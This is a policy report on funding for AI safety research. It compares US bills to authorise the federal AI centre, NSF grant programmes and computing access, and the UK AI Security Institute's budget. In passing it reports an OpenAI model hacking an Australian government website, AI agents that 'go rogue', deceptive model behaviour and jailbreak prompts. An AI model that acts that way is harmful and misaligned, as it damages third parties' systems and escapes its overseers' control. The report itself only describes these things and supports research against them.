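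NIST can still carry research money past the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Its accounts show that its research account carried $81 million from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026, up from $51 million the year before. The programme that includes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology committed $139 million of its $154 million appropriation in 2025. It had 385 posts but the equivalent of only 319 full-time staff. Some vacancies are normal, and these figures cover much more than the centre. But they suggest that NIST can spread a project over more than one year, and that filling posts may be as much of a constraint as the yearly budget cycle. Managers don't know how much new money will arrive next year, which matters more for salaries than for contracts they have already signed.

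Congress could reduce that uncertainty without giving up its yearly vote. The Senate's draft for 2027 keeps $102 million of the International Trade Administration's budget available until September 2028, and a similar clause could give the centre a guaranteed reserve for a second year. Replacing "up to" with "no less than" in the explanatory statement would help even more. NIST would not need a larger budget, and officials could not shrink the centre without going against the appropriations committees.

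Neither change would have kept Burns in his job or the centre's reports public. The administration controlled both because the centre exists at its discretion. H.R. 9363, a House bill sponsored by Obernolte, would establish the centre in law.

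## United States: bills to authorise the federal AI centre

In 2026, members of both parties proposed writing the US centre into law. At least one proposal states no budget, and the largest would provide $100 million a year. None is known to have reached a floor vote by early December.

### What a statute would add

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the furthest advanced of these bills, on 18 June. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee's vote, would require the secretary to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. An administration could still neglect the centre but could not abolish it without Congress.

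The bill also lists the centre's duties, so members of Congress can check its work against them. The director would have to be part of any White House interagency process on AI policy, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions might have given the centre more influence on the June export control decision.

Federal rules on job grades and pay make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. H.R. 9363 would let the secretary set those rules aside for up to 15 technical experts and pay them up to the vice president's salary, just under $300,000 a year. A yearly sum in an explanatory statement cannot give the secretary that authority.

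The bill would not give the director a fixed term, so it would not have kept Collin Burns in the post in April. It also would not have kept the centre's evaluations public, because it allows the director to publish them but does not require it. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, at least required the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, but the substitute text of 22 June dropped that duty.

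Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have NIST establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces bills. NIST could plausibly argue that under this wording it has no duty to set up a centre in a year when Congress provides no money for it. H.R. 9363 has no such condition.

### Three texts compared

Obernolte had already proposed a much larger budget. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its nearly 270 pages cover the centre, safety rules for AI developers, workforce programmes and much else. In February, two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would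 create the centre without authorising any particular sum.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised per year | $20 million | $100 million | No sum stated |
| Fiscal years | 2027 to 2032 | 2027 to 2029 | None stated |
| Total | $120 million | $300 million | None |
| Centre's legal basis expires | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | No expiry date |
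| Listed duties | 7 | 27 | 17 |
| Experts hired outside normal rules | Up to 15 | No limit | Up to 30 across NIST |
| Fees from companies | No | Yes | No |

The totals differ by a factor of two and a half, but they cover different periods. Over the three years that both House texts cover, the draft would authorise $300 million, five times the $60 million in H.R. 9363.

The $120 million also slightly overstates what the centre could have spent. If Congress had passed H.R. 9363 in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would have expired in December 2031, less than three months into the last of the six fiscal years. At an even rate, the centre could have spent a little over $100 million by then. The draft does not have this problem, since its three budget years would end before its three-year limit.

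S. 3952 does not specify a sum for the centre. Congress could still fund it, as it has for three years without any authorisation, but supporters would have no figure to quote when the budget committees decide how much to provide.

Unlike the other two texts, the draft would let the director charge large AI developers and the auditors who check them enough in fees to recover the centre's costs, and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. This is the closest any of the three texts comes to providing dependable funding. The centre would also rely partly on payments from companies whose models it tests, although the companies could not choose whether to pay.

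### How much of the work is research?

Most of the duties in H.R. 9363 concern testing and standards. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, sign voluntary testing agreements with companies, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary guidelines for companies. It would work on defences against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries.

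The clearest research requirement in the House Science Committee's text is outside the list of duties, in a subsection on which AI systems the bill covers. It calls for "a program of measurement research" on what AI systems can and cannot do, and how this changes over time. The bill mentions interpretability only as a possible subject for standards and guidelines. It sets up no grants for universities and does not include alignment among the duties. A director could probably fit some alignment research under measurement or reliability, but the bill would not require it.

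Obernolte's previous bill used the word "safety" more freely. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) summarises that bill's purpose as leadership in research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill refers to security, reliability and risks to the nation or its economy. Much of the testing would be the same in practice, but the change matters more for research on models that misbehave without an attacker, which fits less easily under security.

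The larger draft is closer to a narrow definition of safety research. It would require the centre to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It would also make interpretability part of the centre's basic purpose, and it defines the term to include people's ability to find the causes of deceptive or unintended behaviour.

However, research is one of 27 duties. Others include listing priority occupations for training, examining the supply chain for computer chips and looking for ways to use AI against fraud. The $100 million would also pay for a new oversight system, in which the centre would license independent auditors, review their findings on the largest developers and receive reports of serious incidents. The draft does not divide the sum among these tasks. Safety research would receive only part of it, so the draft does not necessarily offer five times as much research funding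 as H.R. 9363.

S. 3952 mostly assigns research to other programmes. NIST and the Department of Energy would run testbeds, which are facilities for testing AI systems under controlled conditions. They would have to look first for security weaknesses, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own. They would also have to study how to run such tests with less computing power.

A separate prize programme in the same bill could fund work on interpretability, controlling AI systems and preventing misuse. These are among 14 suggested priorities, which also include border security, wireless networks and ship design. Officials "may" set up the programme and "may" include any of the 14, so they could comply without offering any prizes for safety. The U.S. Senate's text does not specify a prize fund, and agencies could run competitions only if Congress appropriated the money.

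### Twenty million or a hundred?

The House Science Committee debated H.R. 9363 on 25 June, a week after its introduction. Members approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, because the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller budget. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the floor.

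He did the same with a second amendment, which would have removed the limit of 15 technical experts. Again he acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right number.

Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman and a co-sponsor, also said he supported a higher sum, but he wanted the committee to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say what might undermine it, but a larger figure could plausibly have lost the bill votes among Republicans who oppose new spending. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

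At the July hearing, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He did not endorse a figure. Obernolte repeated that the centre would really need closer to $100 million a year "when the dust settles".

$20 million would support roughly 31 to 42 people at the staffing costs implied by NIST's 2027 request, and $100 million would support 155 to 211. The limit of 15 experts would be fairly comfortable for the smaller centre, covering more than a third of its staff, but would cover at most a tenth of the larger centre's. This may be why Obernolte wanted to change both the funding and the limit.

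It is hard to show that the centre needs $100 million for the work in H.R. 9363, because the bill leaves out the auditing system that helped to justify that sum in the June draft, and Obernolte gave no breakdown. The centre would also find it difficult to spend a tenfold increase well in a year or two. If the money had to come from NIST's laboratories, it would use nearly 14% of the $725 million that the House committee proposed for them in 2027.

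But $20 million is clearly too low for a bill meant to strengthen the centre, because the president had already requested about $27 million for fiscal 2027 two months before Obernolte introduced the bill. A $20 million authorisation could give opponents a procedural objection to that request, although Congress could waive it. Authorising $30 million to $50 million would have left some room for growth without requiring anyone to defend a tenfold increase.

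### What happened to the NSF's authorised billions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 illustrates the difference between authorising money and appropriating it. The act authorised about $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awards research grants mainly to universities, but the NSF had to wait for yearly budgets to receive any of it. For chip manufacturing and research, the act appropriated more than $50 billion directly.

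| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF, billions of dollars | Appropriated, billions of dollars | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 9.87 | 83% |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 9.06 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 8.75 | 49% |
| Total | 62.08 | 36.74 | 59% |

The 2023 figure includes supplemental money, so it is higher than the regular budget alone. After that, the authorised sums kept rising while appropriations fell or stayed flat. By 2026 the total gap over the four years had reached about $25 billion, and the NSF's appropriation was slightly lower than in fiscal 2022, the year the act passed. The act authorises another $18.9 billion for fiscal 2027, which does not yet have a regular appropriation.

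Part of the explanation is that less than a year after the act became law, Congress and President Biden agreed to limit most of the government's yearly spending in 2024 and 2025. The authorisation did not exempt the NSF from those limits. The members who write research programmes into law also sit on different committees from those who divide up the budget, so it is easier for them to authorise large sums because they don't have to find the money.

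If Congress treated the centre as it treated the NSF over these four years, an authorisation of $20 million would lead to about $12 million a year in funding, and one of $100 million to about $59 million. These estimates are crude, and probably too pessimistic for the smaller sum. Funding the NSF in full in 2026 would have taken another $9 billion, but the centre would need only $10 million more to reach $20 million. Budget committees can find that amount in a $78 billion bill if they want to. Finding the extra $90 million needed to reach $100 million would involve much the same obstacles as the NSF faced, though on a smaller scale.

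The NSF's experience also suggests that supporters of the centre should care less about the sum authorised than they seem to. The hiring powers and the duty to keep a centre open would take effect even if Congress appropriated less than supporters hoped. If Obernolte had to choose, it would be better to give up $80 million of authorisation than the bill's chances of passing.

### Why pre-emption complicates the funding

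The June draft connects the centre to a much more contentious subject, pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would write existing federal programmes into law and also allow pre-emption. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the period, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would remain in force.

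According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal rules would override the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have for the most advanced models.

Pre-emption attracts members who might not otherwise vote for a bigger federal testing centre. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft, argued that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold American companies back against China while doing little for consumers, as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. AI companies have an interest in following one set of rules, and a member who agrees with them may accept new safety rules and $100 million for the centre in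 exchange for pre-emption.

Other members would be voting to suspend protections that their own states had passed. Saxena reports that the override drew more opposition than any other provision in the draft. Some opponents may well want a better-funded centre, but they could not vote for one without also voting for the override.

The exchange is also lopsided, as the NSF figures illustrate. States would lose their powers when the bill became law, while the centre would get its $100 million only if Congress later appropriated the money. A member of Congress could vote to override a working state law and get a federal centre with only half its authorised budget. The fees on developers would reduce that risk, and the draft's safety rules would apply however much Congress appropriated. But a California state legislator would still have good reason to want the money appropriated before the state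 lost its powers.

H.R. 9363 contains no pre-emption, and the committee approved it without a dissenting vote. This suggests that the centre can win support from both parties without pre-emption, whose advocates probably need the centre more than it needs their support. However, this was only one committee, and members agreed partly by postponing the argument about money.

One practical argument for combining the two is that House leaders have limited time for votes. A small bill about an office at NIST is easier to leave off the schedule than a large package that companies are lobbying for.

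### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills, partly because a single bill would have had to pass through up to eight committees. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, including H.R. 9363. The safety rules went separately into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Obernolte said that none of the bills the science committee had approved had reached the House floor, and called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

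Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 others in his party asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and take up AI safeguards. Liccardo said Congress needed to finish Obernolte's legislation. No floor vote on H.R. 9363 or a combined bill has been reported since.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If H.R. 9363 has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Obernolte would have to reintroduce it as a member of the minority. Democrats have less reason to pass it quickly in December if they can write their own version a month later.

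Committee approval does not reliably lead to further action. In September 2024, the same committee approved H.R. 9497, which Obernolte sponsored with the Democrat Ted Lieu and which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed. The committee's page for the bill lists no later action.

A new Congress may be more generous, particularly if Lofgren, who has already said she would back $100 million, becomes chair of the science committee. It may also prefer a different system for testing models. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to require government reviews of powerful models before release. The National Security Agency would carry out the reviews under Department of Commerce regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress took this approach, the centre could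 lose some of its most important testing to an intelligence agency, and the case for giving it $100 million a year would be weaker.

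## United States: National Science Foundation grants and computing access

Congress names the federal AI centre in its spending instructions every year, but it funds university research on AI safety less directly. It gives the NSF a broad budget, and the agency decides how much goes to AI safety. The NSF's $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 had to cover research from astronomy to economics. The agency's clearest attempt to fund AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a two-year programme with a planned budget of $20 million, a quarter of it from a private funder.

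### A call for safe systems

The NSF announced the programme in February 2023 with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, a foundation that it advises. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. In each round, up to five smaller projects could receive as much as $800,000 each over three years, and up to four larger ones as much as $1.5 million each over four years. These maximums add up to the $10 million available per round.

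Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. No other partner payment is known, so the NSF's own share of the plan was probably $15 million.

A learning-enabled system is one with a component that learns from data, such as a car that uses a trained model to recognise pedestrians. Under the call's definition, such a system is safe if undesirable behaviour does not arise when people use it. Undesirable behaviour includes crashes, wrong predictions, unjustified confidence in unfamiliar situations and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The last is very close to what alignment researchers worry about.

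Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and propose a way to check that the system would be safe under those assumptions. High average accuracy was not enough. For example, an applicant might claim that a delivery drone stays at least two metres away from people 99.9% of the time when the wind is below a certain speed, and propose to test this in flight. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system.

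The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a project on jailbreaks would have been out of scope. Its definition is therefore narrower than the federal AI centre's on security, but much broader overall because it includes robots, medical software and power grids.

### Who chose the grants

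An NSF programme officer sent each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten. The experts applied the agency's two standard criteria, the potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. They also judged the applicants' choice of components, their rationale, their safety plan and their plan for testing it. The officer considered this advice and made a recommendation to a division director. Only a grants officer could commit the money, after checking the budget and legal terms. The NSF tried to tell applicants the outcome within six months.

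Peer reviewers gave advice, but only NSF officials decided which proposals to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews and read the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviewer comments, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

Open Philanthropy's contribution added a third to the NSF's own funding for the programme. Open Philanthropy gained up to $15 million of public spending on a subject it cared about, and did not have to run the review process. It probably also reached university groups that would never have applied to it directly. But it gave up the choice of projects, and its influence was limited to whatever it had contributed to the programme's goals and the wording of the call.

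The ratio of three public dollars to each private one may overstate how much research money the private foundation's contribution added, because some of the public money might have gone to similar research anyway. The NSF already funded work on safe robots and reliable control systems, and researchers in those fields could apply to the new programme.

### Mostly robots, vehicles and power grids

In autumn 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned. Seven of the projects dealt with robots, vehicles, other autonomous machines or power grids. Only two were clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from two other universities planned to check AI programs that generate sequences.

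Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania won one of the smaller grants (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). They planned to test their method on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. They would first train the robot on varied and deliberately difficult conditions. During the exercise, the robot would watch for situations unlike anything in its training and balance caution against the chance to learn more. The researchers would then use the new data in the next round of training.

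One of their aims was to work out which data matter most for safety. A robot learns little from another hour of walking on flat ground but a lot from slipping on oil, and Matni said there was not yet a precise theory for measuring the difference. He also said he was "okay with losing a few robots". That is reasonable for robots, but the method would be a poor fit for an AI system whose first serious failure could do great harm.

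The second project is much closer to current concerns about language models. Adams (2024) reports in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois received $800,000, almost certainly in the second round. Researchers often rely on people to label a model's answers as safe or unsafe, which is slow and produces inconsistent labels. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures that a computer can calculate from the answers.

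These measures use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures how much one has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose 80% of a model's answers give a drug dose of 10 mg and the other 20% give 20 mg, but the split becomes 50–50 when the question is reworded. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 30% of the answers by 10 mg, so the distance is 0.3 × 10 = 3 mg. A perfectly consistent model would score zero.

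Checking for consistency would not catch a model that gave the same wrong dose every time, so the team also planned to compare answers with documents from the internet. If the measures revealed a problem, the researchers could retrain an openly available model or, with a closed one, try to improve its answers through repeated prompting.

### No third round

Zhao and Zhang intended to ask the NSF for further support when their grant ended, but they will probably need to find another programme. The NSF now lists Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as archived, and the last deadline was in January 2024. The agency has given no known reason, but it promised only two rounds in its call, so it may have finished what it planned. Some of the larger grants could still run into 2028.

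Grantees met other safety researchers in Philadelphia in February 2025. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most grantees had backgrounds in control theory, software-controlled machines, or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a program behaves. The organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to fill gaps in expertise. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, which the 2023 call had excluded.

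The participants wanted a research programme on AI safety. They argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to profit from, which makes it a good subject for public funding. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for work that many companies could use and none could easily sell. It is weaker for work such as preventing chatbots from giving false answers, since customers will pay for that.

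### Computing power for academics

A university team with a grant may still lack the computing power to study a large model. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics computing time, datasets and models. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, under an executive order by President Biden.

The first invitation was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, MeriTalk reported. In May 2024 the NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects, 27 of which would use NSF-funded computers, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program* describes a team that planned to use brain-inspired algorithms to make language models more transparent and easier to oversee. But FedScoop's *NSF, Energy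 announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* also lists a model for aquatic sciences and a project to identify agricultural pests, which fit the theme very loosely, if at all.

By early 2026 the resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. No figure has been found for the share of computing time that went to safety research. Not all of it should be counted, and the range of projects in the first round suggests that even a broad definition of safety would exclude much of it.

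The spending bill that became law in January 2026 contained $30 million for NAIRR, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list the sum as part of the NSF's budget, so adding it to that total would count it twice. The $30 million is three times the maximum that the federal AI centre could receive that year.

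The amount of computing that $30 million buys depends on the price. This example assumes that one advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour, an invented but plausible price, and uses Nvidia's contribution to the pilot as a typical project. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* describes that contribution as at least four of the company's DGX servers for at least a month. Four servers with eight chips each have 32 chips in total.

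| Use | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One chip for a year | 8,760 | $26,280 |
| One project: 32 chips for 30 days | 23,040 | $69,120 |
| The whole NAIRR budget for fiscal 2026 | 10 million | $30 million |
| A hypothetical company training run: 20,000 chips for 90 days | 43.2 million | $129.6 million |

On these assumptions, the budget would pay for about 434 projects. If a tenth were on safety, those 43 projects would be enough to make a real difference to academic research on the inner workings of openly available models. The whole budget would cover less than a quarter of the hypothetical training run, so academics could not use it to build and study their own frontier model. These figures are optimistic because NAIRR has to pay for staff, data and training as well as chips, although free computing time from companies would let it support more projects.

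On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write NAIRR into law. According to Roll Call, its sponsor, Obernolte, told the committee that as computing needs grow, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". This matters especially for safety because outsiders can check a company's claims about its models only if they can run similar experiments. Neither this bill nor the bill for the federal AI centre had received a floor vote by mid-September.

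The NSF may have given NAIRR some stability without waiting for Congress. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article on the commercial grants website Granted, reports that the agency signed a five-year, $35 million agreement on 1 September. Despite the article's title, the agreement is not permanent. It averages $7 million a year, much less than the $30 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2026, though the two sums probably cover different things.

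### Since the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, meaning a system's ability to work properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, was to lead it, together with the federal AI centre and the NSF. No award under that recommendation is publicly known. DARPA may be funding relevant work through earlier programmes, or may not have announced its plans.

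The NSF has kept funding individual projects. It has committed $320,000 to a one-year Lehigh University project, begun in August 2025, on open-source tools for testing how trustworthy language models are. Two other grants seem to be from about the same period, judging by their budget codes. One is $594,753 for research on controlling systems that generate text and images, whose unpredictable output can be harmful in medicine or education. The other is $349,875 for the University of California, Santa Cruz, to study AI safety in healthcare, with tests in simulations of addiction recovery and mental health support, according to the NSF award notice.

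These three grants total about $1.3 million, roughly an eighth of one year's budget for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. They are only examples, so the NSF's actual spending on safety is certainly higher. They also show little sign of the Action Plan's influence. The Lehigh project started only weeks after the plan came out, so the NSF had probably chosen it beforehand.

The NSF made its big investment in interpretability earlier, in 2024, when it announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build a platform on which researchers can run large language models and observe their internal computations. The grant was almost as large as the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

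### Crowding out and peer review

Supporters of dedicated safety funding worry that other AI research will crowd out safety work in a broad research budget. The NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media, and the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants was less than 1.4% of that.

The NSF also funded safety research outside the dedicated programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* took a random sample of 500 grants that the agency's computing directorate had made between fiscal 2018 and 2022, removed those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by title and abstract. Each year, about 10–15% of the AI money went to work mainly on "trustworthy AI". Robustness and safety received about 6% of the AI money, interpretability 2% and fairness 2%, and the rest of the trustworthy AI share went to privacy. A narrow definition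 of safety would include at most the first two categories, or about 8%. If the same share applied to the whole $800 million, safety would have received $64 million a year, several times the budget of the dedicated programme.

The federation asks readers to treat its estimates cautiously, and nobody seems to have published a newer count. Still, the overall share did not grow in those five years, even though government strategies increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI. This is fairly good evidence that general statements about priorities do not redirect much research money.

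Defenders of broad funding reply that experts choose research better than legislators do. A member of Congress cannot tell whether a proof about neural networks is likely to work, and a definition of safety in a statute would soon be out of date. The 2023 call, for example, excluded adversarial attacks. The NSF could have dropped that exclusion in its next call, but if it had been written into a statute, Congress would have had to pass a new law. Researchers may also relabel existing work to qualify for reserved money, as some applicants to the first NAIRR round perhaps did.

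The federation's figures also give this side some support. The share for privacy research rose from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, and the federation did not attribute the rise to a particular cause. The NSF can evidently move towards a new subject quickly without a law setting a fixed share for it. But the sample had only 100 grants a year, many of them unrelated to AI, so a few large privacy grants could account for much of the increase.

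Peer review is a good reason to keep legislators away from individual grants, but it does not determine how much safety research the country should fund. Reviewers compare proposals. Nobody asks them whether safety should get 8% or 20% of the AI budget, and experts in other fields would have little reason to suggest the larger figure. Somebody has to decide that before review starts. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF and its partners set the sum and reviewers helped to pick the projects. Congress could likewise set a minimum for a safety programme and leave the choice of grants to the agency. A minimum would also make it harder to end the programme after two rounds without an explanation.

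The case for broad funding also assumes that scientific merit will decide who gets the grants, which became less certain in 2026. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports on a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research to fund. Kratsios defended the change at the July hearing, saying that fewer grants now went to groundbreaking ideas and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. When members asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding up, he said he did not know the details.

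If the rule takes effect, whichever administration is in office will decide how to divide a broad appropriation between safety and other AI research. The current administration has promised $5 billion from the NSF, NASA and other agencies to promote AI in science, while overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Safety researchers could apply for some of the $5 billion, but its stated purpose is to help scientists use AI.

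## United Kingdom: a government institute and grants shared with companies

The UK AI Security Institute has a planned budget of £60 million a year but no dedicated legislation. Ministers created it in 2023 and set its budget, which the House of Commons then approves as a small part of a much larger departmental total. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, again on a minister's decision.

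### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He did not need a bill, because the institute was part of an existing ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a DSIT directorate, a unit with no separate legal existence.

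Ministers could also rename the institute on their own. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Parliament received a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ten days later. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee that same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

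Some members thought the change went beyond the name. In a debate that December, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the independent member Shockat Adam complained that the government had turned the institute away from algorithmic bias, discrimination and human rights. That is a loss if safety is defined broadly, but the change seems to have done little damage to safety in the narrow sense, since the institute launched its largest programme of alignment grants five months after the renaming.

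### A flat budget, then £120 million more

Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor (finance minister), pledged £240 million to the institute in the June 2025 Spending Review, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The Treasury uses this review to set departments' budgets for several years. In its research plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) divided the sum into £60 million a year for four years, which it described as enough "to maintain current operations". The table compares this with the plans for ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious and risky research.

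| Financial year | Institute, £ million | ARIA, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 184 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 220 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 300 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 300 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 400 |

The institute's budget fell 13%, from a final £69 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2026/27. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

A new chancellor, John Healey, announced the extra £120 million 16 months after the Spending Review. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as money for testing, research and technical standards, but does not give the period it covers. If ministers spread it over the three years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than it had expected. If they started a year earlier, in 2026/27, it would have £90 million a year.

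Recent events probably explain the change of mind. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The industry association techUK had also asked for a larger institute budget before the chancellor announced one.

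According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the government's AI security initiatives come to more than £415 million. Most of this is for work such as using AI to detect biological threats or defend computer networks, which may well make the country safer but does not study whether AI systems behave as intended. On a narrow definition, at most the institute's £120 million, or 29% of the total, counts as AI safety research.

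Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit would investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. Its investigators may learn things useful to researchers, but their work is closer to policing than research.

### What members of parliament vote on

The Commons approves the institute's funding as a small part of a larger total. In the memorandum accompanying its Estimate for 2026/27, DSIT (2026) explains that Parliament votes on four budget totals and on the cash needed to pay for them. The government classifies research as capital spending, so the institute's £60 million falls within a capital total of £15.2 billion, of which it makes up 0.4%.

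The Estimate divides the totals into broad headings. The institute probably belongs under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", which has a capital budget of £451 million and covers AI as well as broadband and telecoms research. The memorandum mentions the institute by name only in a table of research spending near the end. DSIT included the table because the Commons science and technology committee asked for it, and warned that it "does not represent a firm spending commitment".

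To find the 13% cut, members had to read as far as this table and a one-sentence note, where it is attributed to the Spending Review. They could not vote on the cut separately, and only the government can propose an increase. The same memorandum contains a £150 million increase, two and a half times the institute's budget, for a unit that mainly pays for computing power and investments in British AI companies.

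Approval does not fix how the money is divided either. DSIT's ministers could redirect unspent money during the year, and the department said its longer-term figures should be treated as a guide. According to UK Parliament, a technology secretary told a committee about a record rise in research spending and presented it as the chancellor's decision. The chancellor does usually make such decisions.

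### The department disappears

DSIT published its memorandum on 27 May 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and split DSIT's functions among other ministries. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet issued two days later, reports the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister.

The institute may have gained from this, because it is now closer to the centre of power. Burnham also let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet, a first according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. But the wider reorganisation of technology policy divided experts, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth,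 warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also reports that the Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that each new department initially costs at least £15 million, which is a quarter of the AI institute's yearly budget.

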